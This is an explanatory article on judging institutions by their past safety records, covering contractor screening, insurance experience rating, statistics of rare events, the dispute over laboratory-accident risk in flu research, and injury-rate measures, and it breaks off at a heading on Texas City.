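# Using institutions' past performance to judge their capacity to manage novel technological risks

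## What does it mean to judge an institution by its record?

Judging an institution by its record means using how it handled past dangers to predict how it will handle others. The institution may be a company, a public agency or a government. Its record is what people know about its past successes and failures. Most uses of such records are routine and concern familiar dangers like falls and fires. More recently, people have also used them to predict how institutions will handle new technologies whose dangers have little history, particularly artificial intelligence (AI).

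Hiring contractors is the clearest case. The Campbell Institute, a workplace-safety centre at the US National Safety Council, studied how 14 organisations manage their contractors. Inouye reported in *New Research Identifies 5 Best Practices for Keeping Contractors Safe* (2015) that all 14 checked a contractor's injury and insurance-claims figures before hiring, typically for the last three years. Some buyers use exact thresholds. Under EFCOG's *Recommended Criteria and Thresholds for Safety and Health (S&H) Metrics*, guidance for US Department of Energy sites, a subcontractor's three-year injury rates should be no higher than its industry's average. One work-related death in those three years rules the firm out, unless the buyer has a separate review for specialist firms.

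Insurers similarly use past performance to set prices. US employers buy workers' compensation insurance, which pays for injuries at work, and NCCI's *ABCs of Experience Rating* explains how an employer's own losses raise or lower its premium. The insurer compares about three years of those losses with the average for employers in the same line of work. Those other employers are the reference class, the set of past cases to which one compares a new case. For a roofing firm, the reference class is other roofing firms. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in the reference class. If 3 in every 100 roofers had a recorded injury last year, the base rate was 3% a year.

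Commentators on AI reason in the same way from much less evidence. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, drew on the response to COVID-19 to doubt that governments would cope with AI, despite the objection, recorded in the same post, that one pandemic is just one example. Kidd (2022), in *How will the world respond to "AI x-risk warning shots"*, asked whether we can infer anything about AI from the responses to COVID-19 and Hiroshima.

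### Four steps from a record to a prediction

Suppose a refinery needs a new roof on one of its buildings, and a roofing firm with no recorded injury in three years bids for the job. Hiring the firm on the strength of that record takes four steps:

1. Observation: the refinery looks at the record and finds three years without a recorded injury.
2. Trait: it infers something lasting behind the record, such as careful supervision.
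3. Persistence: it assumes that past performance on a danger predicts later performance on the same danger, so a firm that prevented falls last year will prevent them next year.
4. Transfer: it assumes that performance on one kind of danger predicts performance on another, so a firm that prevents falls will also work safely beside tanks of flammable liquid.

An argument from how a government handled COVID-19 to how it would handle AI follows the same steps as the roofing firm example. Any one step can fail even if the others hold.

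An institution's record is an unreliable guide when it is incomplete or when the result depends on the method of calculation. Manjourides and Dennerlein (2019), in *Testing the associations between leading and lagging indicators*, warn that under-reporting may distort construction firms' injury figures. Honest figures can mislead too. In a worked example from EFCOG, a firm has three injuries in one year and none in the next two. Its three-year rate is 1.36 injuries per 200,000 hours if the cases and hours worked are each averaged first, but 0.93 if the three yearly rates are averaged.

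We can't infer an institution's traits from its record if luck produced that record. Insurers account for this in their prices. NCCI compares two employers of similar size in the same trade, one with a single $50,000 loss and the other with ten $5,000 losses. The totals are equal, but NCCI expects the second employer to cost more in future, because any of its ten accidents could have been far worse. The pricing formula therefore gives most weight to the first $18,000 of each loss (the figure in most states). That portion comes to $18,000 for the first employer and $50,000 for the second.

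The formula also gives a small employer's own record less weight than a large one's. A small firm can go years without a claim and then have one injury that costs many times all the premiums it ever paid, so NCCI reduces both the penalty for the injury and the credit for the clean years. WCIRB's *Experience Modification*, the equivalent guide from California's rating bureau, explains that it is fairly easy to predict the losses of a large group of firms and much harder to predict whether one firm in the group will have an accident, so a small roofing company's clean record is mostly evidence about roofing in general rather than about that company.

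Performance fails to persist because institutions change. Supervisors leave, owners cut budgets, and a bad accident sometimes leads to reform, so an old record can make a firm look better or worse than it is now. Insurers therefore drop the oldest year at each renewal. Even so, a rating that takes effect in January 2021 normally uses data from 2017, 2018 and 2019 policies, so its newest data are already a year old.

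An institution's record is a poor guide to how it will manage a new danger that calls for different abilities. Checking harnesses, for example, does nothing to detect flammable vapour. Buyers and insurers mostly rely on records of similar work. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes an Air Force competition in which officials graded each bidder's past contracts by their resemblance to the new work, from "essentially the same" to "little or none". They weighed relevance, recency and quality before assigning an overall level of confidence. Everyday record-checking probably owes much of its success to comparing similar tasks, which people no longer do when they use an institution's handling of a virus to predict its handling of AI.

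US federal purchasing rules address many of the same points. In *15.305 Proposal evaluation*, a section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, past performance is "one indicator" of a bidder's ability. Officials must consider the information's source, context, currency and relevance, as well as trends in the bidder's performance. Bidders may also report past problems and what they did to correct them. A 2025 rewrite of the regulation loosened these requirements. Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 15 Crosswalk*, a law firm's comparison of the two versions, shows that officials must still evaluate past performance unless they document a reason not to, but no longer have to explain how they will treat its relevance and source. Agencies have begun to use the new text in place of the codified one, as the Department of Health and Human Services did in its *FAR Class Deviation 2026-01 Amendment 2* (2026).

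### Which institution has the record?

The word "institution" can mean a single organisation, such as a chemical company or an AI developer, or a public agency with a defined job, such as a customs service or a drug regulator. It can also mean a whole government, often together with the society around it, as when somebody says that "the United States" handled a pandemic badly. Political economists also use the word for rules. *Governance Data*, following Douglass North, defines institutions as the formal and informal "rules of the game", which have no safety record to judge because they do not act.

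People often shift from one of these meanings to another, usually from a country to one of its agencies. Gingerich tested that inference in *Governance Indicators and the Level of Analysis Problem* (2012), with a survey of more than 2,800 public employees at 30 agencies in Bolivia, Brazil and Chile. Capacity often varied more between agencies in the same country than between the three public sectors as a whole. National reputations were also poor guides to how agencies with the same function, such as customs services, compared across countries. Three countries are a small sample, and a survey of employees measures capacity only indirectly, but the finding is a reason to doubt forecasts of a future AI regulator's competence that rely on its country's general reputation.

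National governance scores summarize a whole country, so they hide differences within it. Andrews (2014) objects to single indicators of governance because they average out variation that matters to the overall picture. Brookings' *It's complicated*, a review of 25 years of measuring governance, also finds that weaknesses vary within a country.

Inferring a government's capacity from one agency's record is no safer. A country with an excellent health agency could still do badly in a pandemic, because the outcome also depends on hospitals, legislatures and the willingness of millions of people to change their habits. A different mix of institutions will deal with AI, and some of them may not exist yet. A company's record is also hard to separate from its regulator's. If a refinery has a good record partly because its inspector is strict, that record is weak evidence of how the company would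 perform under a lax one.

Even one company can be hard to define, because it may merge, change its name, lose its best engineers to a rival or hand the dangerous work to a subcontractor. Under *15.305 Proposal evaluation*, officials should therefore take into account the records of predecessor companies, key staff and major subcontractors where these are relevant. A joint venture with no record of its own is judged by the records of its members. Purchasing officials have to decide case by case whether a record belongs to the firm or to the people who have since left it.

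### Records, capacity and luck

A track record is also different from an assessment of capacity. Capacity is an institution's ability to notice, prevent and contain a danger, whether or not anything has yet tested it. Assessors look for it in audits, checklists, emergency plans and staffing. Track records rely on lagging indicators, which count harm already done, such as a roofing firm's injury rate. Capacity assessments rely on leading indicators, which measure safeguards, such as how many of the firm's harnesses are overdue for inspection.

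Ideally, an institution's safeguards would predict the harm it causes. Manjourides and Dennerlein compared safeguards with injuries in 2,148 construction contractors, using a 17-point scale of safety management with questions such as whether the firm has a full-time safety manager. Among firms with injuries, each extra point was associated with a recorded injury rate about 9% lower. Scores for hazard-specific safety programmes, such as eye protection, showed no consistent link with injuries. This is modest support for capacity assessments. The raw correlation between the management score and the injury rate was only −0.04, so the link appears only in the statistical model. The firms also filled in the survey as part of winning work, and the data cover a single year, so they don't show whether a good score in one year predicts fewer injuries in the next.

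An emergency plan can pass every audit and still fail the first time anyone uses it, and only the institution's record would show that. A record, however, contains nothing about dangers the institution has never faced. Andrews recommends looking at ends first and means afterwards. This is sensible advice for schools or roads, where results arrive every year, but it is harder to follow when the first bad result could be a catastrophe.

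A good outcome is also different from a good decision. A roofer who leaves the harness in the van and comes down unhurt made a bad decision and had a good outcome. If the roofer slips and catches the gutter, that is a near miss, an event that could have ended in serious harm but did not. The injury count for that day is the same as if everybody had worn a harness. Chance can also affect the size of a loss. NCCI gives the example of two fatal accidents, one to a worker in their twenties with a spouse and three children, the other to a worker in their fifties with no dependants. The insurer pays much more for the first, though both employers may have taken the same care.

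Successful prevention is also hard to judge from a record. An agency that prevents a disaster usually can't prove that it would have happened, and critics can fairly ask whether it would have. An agency that acted sensibly on the evidence it had may still preside over a disaster. Judging the decision requires knowing what the institution knew at the time and what else it could have done, and most records include neither.

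### What makes a risk novel

A technological risk is novel when the technology hasn't been used long enough for anyone to estimate its failure rate from its own history, though the harm can be ordinary. For example, an AI system that gives a customer bad financial advice causes a familiar kind of loss, but nobody has decades of figures to estimate how often it will happen.

Insurers meet this problem early because they have to price the risk. They are excluding AI from liability cover because there is "no track record of claims to model", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that by April 2026 US state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude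 AI-related damages from corporate policies. It also applies the Berliner framework, nine criteria that insurers have used for more than four decades to decide whether a risk is insurable. Generative AI fails three of them outright: loss frequency, because there is no base rate; maximum possible loss; and information asymmetry, because insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards that customers describe exist.

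Because of that last failure, an assessment of capacity cannot easily fill the gap. Some insurers have turned to technical evaluations of AI models as a substitute for claims history. In a June 2026 report quoted in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting". Evaluations measure how models perform on controlled tests rather than in use, where the losses happen.

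US purchasing officials may not judge a bidder with no record either favourably or unfavourably on past performance, according to the statute in FindLaw's *Policy regarding consideration of contractor past performance*. This rule works because officials can compare bidders on other things, such as price and technical quality. A government deciding how far to rely on AI developers, or a citizen deciding how far to rely on the government, has less other information and cannot always wait for a record. So people use records from elsewhere. Insurers have drawn on cyber insurance, a market that took roughly 20 years to mature, although CSIS notes that AI is spreading much faster.

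*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, compares AI with nuclear secrecy, recombinant DNA (the splicing of genes from different organisms) and the polygraph, or lie detector. Efforts to control the three had different results. Officials came to use nuclear secrecy to silence critics, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building the bomb. A citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts spent the autumn of 1976 questioning scientists from Harvard and MIT about recombinant DNA. The city adopted binding rules in February 1977 and later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Use of the polygraph was largely uncontrolled outside the courts. A US government study in 1983 found limited evidence that it worked and estimated that employers outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year.

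The essay acknowledges that "no historical case offers a perfect analogy" and uses its three cases to identify options for governing AI. This is more modest than forecasting, which requires deciding which case AI most resembles. A forecaster who chooses Cambridge will expect public debate to produce workable rules, while one who chooses the polygraph will expect the technology to be everywhere before anyone has checked it.

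## How much can a record of rare events prove, and which cases belong in it?

When an outcome is rare, a forecaster can usually draw only weak conclusions from the record of one historical case, even a promising one. A few short formulas show how weak these conclusions are.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an institution has gone n years without a failure. If its true failure rate is p per year and the years are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they don't reject solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call the 3/n approximation the rule of three.

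Thirty clean years are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 10% a year. The space shuttle's 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster were consistent with losing about one flight in eight. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 1,000 a year takes about 3,000 clean years, which only a large group of similar institutions could supply. The shortcut is inaccurate for very short records, where the exact formula is better. For a roofing firm with three clean years, the exact bound is 63%, so the record alone can't rule out that the firm has accidents in most years.

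*Laboratory Exposure to Influenza A H2N2, Germany, 2004–2005* found no infections among laboratory workers who may have been exposed to a flu virus, but cautioned that the small number of people limited its conclusions. If a study tested 25 people and found no infections, the result would still be compatible with an infection risk of about 12%.

The upper bound is the highest failure rate consistent with the record. For a best guess, a forecaster can instead use Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that every failure rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely before seeing the record (a "uniform prior"). After f failures in n trials, the estimated chance of failure on the next trial is (f + 1)/(n + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record and calculating the failure rate.

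Three clean years give a 1/5, or 20%, chance of a failure in the next year, and thirty give 1/32, or about 3%. With no record, the forecast is 50%, which would be absurd for most accidents. Even the 20% depends more on the starting assumption than on the three years of evidence. It also depends on the unit of counting. Treating the same three years as 36 clean months gives a 24.5% chance of a failure in the next twelve months.

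### Combining one record with its group

A better starting point is the record of similar institutions. The forecaster takes a weighted average of the institution's own failure rate and its group's rate:

forecast = w × own rate + (1 − w) × group rate, where w = n/(n + k)

Here n is the length of the institution's own record, and k is the length at which that record gets half the weight. Suppose roofing firms have a serious accident in 10% of years on average, and k is 12 years. If a firm has gone three years without a serious accident, its own record gets a weight of 3/(3 + 12), or 20%, so the forecast falls from 10% to 8%. After 36 such years, the weight is 75% and the forecast is 2.5%. Laplace's rule is the special case with a group rate of 50% and a k of 2.

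The right value of k depends on how much the members of the group differ. In the standard statistical model, a k of 12 fits a trade in which firms' true accident rates have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. If the standard deviation is 3 points, k rises to 99, and three clean years lower the forecast only from 10% to 9.7%, because a clean record is mostly luck when firms are nearly alike.

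Workers' compensation insurers can estimate these weights because they have data on many employers over many years. For a novel technological risk, nobody has a group rate or knows how much institutions differ, so the forecaster has to estimate both by judgment.

### From one danger to another

The formulas so far assume that the danger stays the same. An institution's record is even weaker evidence of how it will handle a different danger. Suppose every institution is either capable, and mishandles 20% of episodes, or incapable, and mishandles 60%. If the two kinds are equally common, the forecast chance that an unknown institution will mishandle an episode is 40%.

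If the institution then mishandles an episode, the odds that it is incapable rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%, because incapable institutions do this three times as often as capable ones. The forecast probability of another failure on the same danger becomes 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%, ten percentage points higher than before the episode.

For a new danger, the forecaster also has to ask whether the trait carries over. The forecast is 50% if it does and 40% if it doesn't, so if the two are equally likely, the forecast is 45%. The table gives the results for some other records.

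| Record on the old danger | Odds of incapable to capable | Forecast for the same danger | Forecast for a new danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1:1 | 40% | 40% |
| One success | 1:2 | 33% | 37% |
| One failure | 3:1 | 50% | 45% |
| Two independent failures | 9:1 | 56% | 48% |

A failure is stronger evidence if capable institutions hardly ever fail. If capable institutions mishandle 5% of episodes and incapable ones mishandle 80%, a single failure raises the forecast chance of mishandling the same danger from 42.5% to about 76%, and of mishandling the new danger to about 59%. Two people who agree that an institution failed can therefore draw very different conclusions if they have different views of how often a capable institution would have failed in the same situation.

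The example also assumes that institutions in general mishandle the new danger as often as the old one. For a novel risk, the 40% is a guess, and an error in it could easily be larger than the five points that the failure added.

### Shared causes and very large losses

The table's last row applies only if the two failures are independent. Suppose a health agency is slow to approve tests and slow to warn hospitals, and both delays come from one director's decision to wait. The second delay then follows whether or not the agency is otherwise capable, so it adds no information. The odds stay at 3:1 and the forecast at 50%. If the second failure follows automatically only half the time, the odds rise to 4:1 and the forecast to 52%, compared with 56% for independent failures.

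In a record of n cases where every pair has a correlation of r, the cases give about as much information on the average failure rate as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Ten cases with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent cases. A long list of mistakes from one crisis may therefore be little better as evidence than a single mistake.

Average losses are also a poor guide when a few huge events cause most of the harm. Suppose that each year a company has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage and otherwise causes $1 million. Its true average is about $11 million a year. About 90% of ten-year records contain no billion-dollar year and show an average of $1 million, which is eleven times too low. The rest show an average of at least $100 million, which is more than nine times too high.

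Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed. In extreme cases, even a very long record doesn't give a reliable average. If losses above any given size are only twice as common as losses above double that size, the theoretical average is infinite, and the average in a real record tends to climb as larger losses occur. NCCI gives most weight to the first part of each loss, which is reasonable for pricing a roofing firm's premium, but someone worried about catastrophes can't discount the largest losses in this way.

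### Choosing the reference class

This arithmetic assumes that the forecaster knows which cases to count. A small roofing firm that works at refineries can be classed with roofers, small firms or refinery contractors, and each class may have a different accident rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that it affects all the main interpretations of probability, including the view that a probability is a degree of belief. Someone who holds that view still needs a reason to base the probability on one class rather than another.

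Hájek proposed treating conditional probabilities as basic. An accident has one probability given that the firm is a roofer and another given that it is a small firm working at refineries, but no single probability independent of how the firm is described. This explains what the numbers mean, but doesn't settle which of them the refinery should act on. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly argues that the difficulty is deciding which objective considerations should constrain a person's confidence, and that changing the interpretation of probability doesn't remove it.

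Narrowing the class makes its members more alike but leaves fewer of them. All roofers might supply 50,000 years of data, while small roofers with refinery experience might supply 40. Insurers can test different groupings against thousands of later claims and keep the one that predicts best, but nobody can do that for a single government and a single new technology.

Even so, good evidence supports starting a forecast from a reference class. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that people planning a project concentrate on its details and neglect how similar projects turned out. Kahneman later called focusing on the details the inside view and looking at similar projects the outside view. His own example was a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, which expected to finish in about two years. When Kahneman asked about comparable teams, one member recalled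 that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken at least seven years. The team ended up taking eight years to finish.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure. The planner collects finished projects of the same type, works out how far their costs exceeded the forecasts, and adjusts the new forecast by that amount. In a study of 258 transport projects, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found average cost overruns of about 45% for rail and 20% for roads. A planner would need strong evidence to trust an engineer's detailed estimate for a new railway over that record.

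Planners of railways have many finished railways to compare, but people forecasting a novel technological risk may disagree about which class to use.

### A dispute over laboratory accidents

One such disagreement concerned research on enhanced flu viruses. The virologist Ron Fouchier and colleagues at Erasmus MC, a medical centre in Rotterdam, studied how bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that a modified virus might infect a laboratory worker and start a pandemic. In 2014 the US government paused funding for new experiments of this kind while it assessed the risks.

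No such accident had happened, so there was no failure rate to look up. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, used the closest record they could find. It covered US laboratories registered to handle "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government regulates as severe threats. Their calculation had three steps:

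1. Between 2004 and 2010, workers in laboratories at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), the second-highest level of containment, caught four infections. The programme had about 2,044 laboratory-years of work in that time. Four divided by 2,044 is about 0.2% per laboratory-year.
2. Simple models put the chance that a worker infected with a transmissible flu virus would start a global outbreak at 5% to 60%. A more detailed simulation put it at 10% to 20%.
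3. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

They repeated the calculation with data from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), whose own BSL-3 laboratories had three infections in 634,500 hours of work. That is about one infection per 100 years of full-time work, which gives a pandemic risk of 0.05% to 0.6% per worker-year.

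Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons why these figures could be too high or too low. Most of the flu research took place in laboratories with extra protection beyond BSL-3, and vaccines could reduce the risk. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included work at lower and higher containment levels, because nobody had published separate figures for BSL-3. The true BSL-3 rate must therefore be higher than 0.2%. Four events are also so few that, even if the reference class were exactly right, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.05% to 0.5%.

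Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), replied that the US data were the wrong reference class for his work in Rotterdam. None of the infections in the data involved a virus, and ordinary BSL-3 laboratories lacked many of the safeguards in Rotterdam, where staff handled the viruses through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets. He started from 70,000 person-years of work without a viral infection and reduced the estimated infection rate for each safeguard.

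| Evidence or safeguard | Fouchier's adjustment | Infections per person-year, at most |
|---|---|---|
| No viral infections in the US data | fewer than 1 in 70,000 | 1.4 in 100,000 |
| Airtight cabinets, training, work in pairs | 10 times fewer | 1.4 in 1 million |
| Vaccination of staff | 65% fewer | 5 in 10 million |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 80% fewer | 1 in 10 million |

Ten people had access to the laboratory, so Fouchier expected less than one infection in a million years. He also lowered the estimated chance of onward spread, which had been 5% to 60%. Vaccinated and treated workers would shed about 100 times less virus, quarantine would cut their contacts about 100-fold, and a virus adapted to ferrets would spread at most half as well in humans. Together these adjustments make onward spread 20,000 times less likely. Fouchier concluded that an infection with onward spread would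 happen far less often than once in 33 billion years.

*Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape* (Klotz, 2015) compares Fouchier's estimate of one infection in a million laboratory-years with a rate of 2 in 1,000 from the US statistics, a 2,000-fold difference. When onward spread is included, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million.

Very little of that gap comes from the accident data. Replacing four infections with fewer than one accounts for a factor of 4. Counting people instead of laboratories accounts for another factor of 3.4, because the average US laboratory had about 34 approved workers and Fouchier's had ten. Multiplied together, these make a factor of about 14. The remaining factor of nearly 3 million comes from estimates of how well the safeguards work and how the virus would behave in humans.

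### The rejoinder

In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby first objected to the inference drawn from zero infections. Observing no infections in n laboratory-years doesn't show that the rate is below 1/n. The rule of three puts the upper bound at 3/n, which for 2,044 laboratory-years is about 0.15% per laboratory-year, barely lower than their original figure of 0.2%.

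Even this bound is too low, because Fouchier excluded bacterial infections but still counted the laboratory-years of bacterial laboratories. If, say, a quarter of the 2,044 laboratory-years had involved viruses at BSL-3, the bound would be about 0.6%, three times the rate he was trying to reduce. Lipsitch and Inglesby also knew of no evidence that virology laboratories have fewer accidents than bacteriology laboratories. Viral infections had occurred in high-containment laboratories in other countries, including Singapore and Taiwan.

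They called the tenfold reduction for better facilities "arbitrary", and argued that the reductions for vaccines and drugs counted some protection twice, because the 0.2% already partly reflected the vaccines or prompt treatment that many workers in the US data had received. The safeguards also would not help if a virus left the laboratory by mistake. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff sent dangerous material out of containment because they believed it was harmless.

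In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, Fouchier (2015) later accepted that the factor of ten was an assumption that needed further analysis, that vaccines weren't readily available for some of the viruses, and that safety equipment can't stop someone from deliberately removing a virus. He held to his main point, that general accident data don't account for the type of pathogen or the precautions at a particular laboratory, and noted that the CDC incidents hadn't infected anyone.

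Fouchier had a good case for some discount. Airtight cabinets probably reduce the risk, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that risk assessors should take extra safeguards into account. But the class that best matches the research is too small to show how large the discount should be. Fouchier noted that a decade of flu transmission studies had produced no recorded infections, and that just over a handful of laboratories had done such work. If six laboratories had worked for all ten years, the upper bound on the infection rate would be 3/60, or 5% per laboratory-year, which is far too high to support a figure of one in a million.

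The official US assessment, by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, was much closer to the critics' estimates. It put the chance of an accidental pandemic from this research at 0.002% to 0.1% a year for the whole United States, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. That is far higher than Fouchier's estimate but lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, which was for a single laboratory. Two of the firm's staff, Ritterson and Casagrande, later called for more basic research on how laboratory accidents happen in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017).

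### Accident data up to 2026

Later records have not settled the dispute. The US Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations at the end of 2024. It has recorded no deaths among laboratory workers from this work since 2003, and no illness among the public. If the number of organisations was similar throughout, that is about 5,000 organisation-years without an outbreak, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.06% a year on the risk of an outbreak at each organisation. This bound is within Lipsitch and Inglesby's range of 0.01% to 0.1%, so the record would not refute the lower part of their estimate even if every organisation had done comparable flu research, which few did.

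There is even less evidence on onward spread. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) reports that none of the 11 infections in the US data from 2004 to 2010, across all containment levels, spread to anyone else. Eleven cases without spread can't rule out a chance of up to about 24% that any one infection would spread, and a transmissible flu virus would probably spread more easily than the pathogens in those cases.

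Canada has better data because licensed laboratories must report every exposure. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) counted 322 incidents that exposed 668 people and caused nine infections, none of which spread. Somebody noticed the exposure when it happened in only four of the nine cases. This matters for Fouchier's estimate because he considered an exposure unlikely to go unnoticed, and quarantine and antiviral drugs work only if somebody notices in time. He could fairly answer that six of the nine infections were *Salmonella* or *E. coli*, caught in laboratories quite unlike his.

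*Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) extended the count to the end of 2022 and found 10 confirmed infections and 15 suspected ones. It also gives the number of active licences each year, which add up to 6,795 licence-years. The confirmed infections give a rate of about 0.15% per licence-year, close to the US figure of 0.2%. The match may be a coincidence, since a licence isn't the same as a laboratory and the Canadian data include much work with less dangerous pathogens.

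The choice of years also affects the apparent trend. A record ending in 2022 would suggest steady improvement in Canada, where the laboratory exposure rate was 9.4 incidents per 100 licences in 2018 and 3.7 in 2022. But *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reported 63 incidents for 2023, up from 39 in 2022.

Worldwide figures are larger but harder to use. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study that found 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, most of them linked to errors in following procedures. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* notes that such lists are incomplete, partly because they depend on laboratories to report their own accidents.

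*Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) notes that high-containment laboratories don't routinely test staff who have no symptoms, so some infections may never be counted. In its simulations of a virus like the one that causes COVID-19, one infected worker led to an outbreak of at least 50 people 42% of the time without routine testing. Weekly testing cut this to between 20% and 30%. The paper gives the number of laboratories at the highest containment level, 51 in 2023, but says only that there are at least thousands at the next level down, BSL-3. Without a BSL-3 total, nobody can calculate an accident rate from the worldwide list of accidents.

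## How are safety records measured, and what do the measures miss?

Employers know how many hours their staff work, so they can calculate an injury rate. In the United States the usual measure is the total recordable incident rate (TRIR):

TRIR = (recordable cases × 200,000) ÷ hours worked

An injury or illness is recordable if it causes death, loss of consciousness, days off work, restricted duties or a transfer to another job, or if it needs more than first aid. The total recordable incident rate (TRIR) is the number of recordable cases per 200,000 hours worked. A hundred full-time employees work about that many hours a year, so a TRIR of 2 means about 2 recordable cases per 100 full-time workers a year.

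Buyers use the rate to screen contractors, for example at US Department of Energy sites, and companies use it to compare themselves with rivals and to set managers' bonuses. It is easy to calculate and is defined the same way for every US employer. But it counts a four-stitch cut to a finger the same as a death, and it leaves out near misses.

### How much of an injury rate is luck?

*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) examines whether the rate is precise enough for these uses. It treats each hour of work as a separate trial with the same small chance of injury, then calculates which underlying rates are compatible with a given record. A company with one injury in 200,000 hours has a TRIR of 1.00, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 5.66. If the company has two injuries in the next 200,000 hours, its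 rate doubles, but chance alone could easily explain the difference.

Narrowing the interval to a width of 0.1, for example from 0.95 to 1.05, takes about 300 million hours of work, or a year's work for about 150,000 people. Very few companies can therefore justify reporting even one decimal place. Justifying two decimal places, which many companies report, would take about 30 billion hours.

Suppose a buyer choosing a roofing contractor rejects any firm whose three-year injury rate is above the industry average of 2.5 per 100 full-time workers a year. A firm with 20 full-time workers puts in 120,000 hours over three years, so it passes with one injury (a rate of 1.67) and fails with two (3.33). If its underlying rate is exactly average, it still has a 44% chance of failing. A firm of the same size with twice that underlying rate has a 20% chance of passing.

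Hallowell and colleagues studied 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. They fitted a statistical model to each company's past injuries and checked how well it predicted later ones. The best models accounted for only 2–4% of the variation, so they concluded that recordable injuries are almost entirely random. A company's past injury rate was a reasonable predictor only when it covered at least 100 months. They found no discernible link between the injury rate and deaths.

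The dataset's stated size, 3.26 trillion hours, can hardly be right, because the ten companies would have needed about 109 million full-time workers between them. The findings about prediction and deaths depend on the data, though the confidence intervals come from a formula that doesn't use that total. Deaths are also so rare that ten companies may have had too few for a modest link to show.

Some companies are safer than others, even if their injury figures are "almost entirely random". Roofers who never wear a harness, for example, are more likely to fall than those who wear one. But recordable injuries are rare enough that chance explains most of the difference between one year's figure and the next.

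### Do small injuries predict deaths?

In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, an American writer on accident prevention, estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 incidents without injury. Many safety managers concluded from this "safety triangle" that preventing small accidents would also prevent deaths. The construction data contradict that idea, but data from US mines partly support it.

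*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 and tested whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there the next. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year.

| One more of these in a year | Odds of a death the next year | Odds after allowing for hours worked and other incidents |
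|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.6 times as high | 37% higher |
| Injury causing lost or restricted days | 10% higher | 1% higher (not significant) |
| Other recordable injury | 19% higher | 1% higher (not significant) |
| Reportable incident without injury | 8% higher | 2% higher |

Much of the difference between the two columns probably comes from size, since mines with more workers have more injuries and deaths. A later study, *Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020), analysed 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017 and tested each type of incident separately, again allowing for hours worked. This time an extra recordable injury raised the odds of a death by 4% and an extra near miss by 3%, and both results were statistically significant.

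Despite these findings, injury rates could still be useless for judging an individual company. In the later study, a mine had roughly a 0.23% chance of a fatal accident in a given year. Raising the odds by 4% brings that to about 0.24%. Researchers can detect a change this small across 25,000 mines, but it doesn't help someone compare two contractors.

The type of incident also matters. Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020) compared the causes of injuries and deaths in the mining data in *Heinrich Revisited*. Handling materials caused about 35% of the less serious recordable injuries and hand tools another 21%, but neither was among the ten main causes of death. Powered haulage, which includes trucks and conveyors, caused 29% of deaths but only 6% of the less serious injuries. Mines have to report an incident without injury only if it is serious, such as a roof fall, a fire or a flood, which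 is probably why near misses were a better predictor than minor injuries.

A measure of severity predicted deaths better still. After allowing for hours worked, mines with more than 100 lost or restricted working days in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year, compared with mines that had none. An assessor who wants to predict deaths should therefore give more weight to serious injuries and dangerous incidents than to the total count.

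### Texas City

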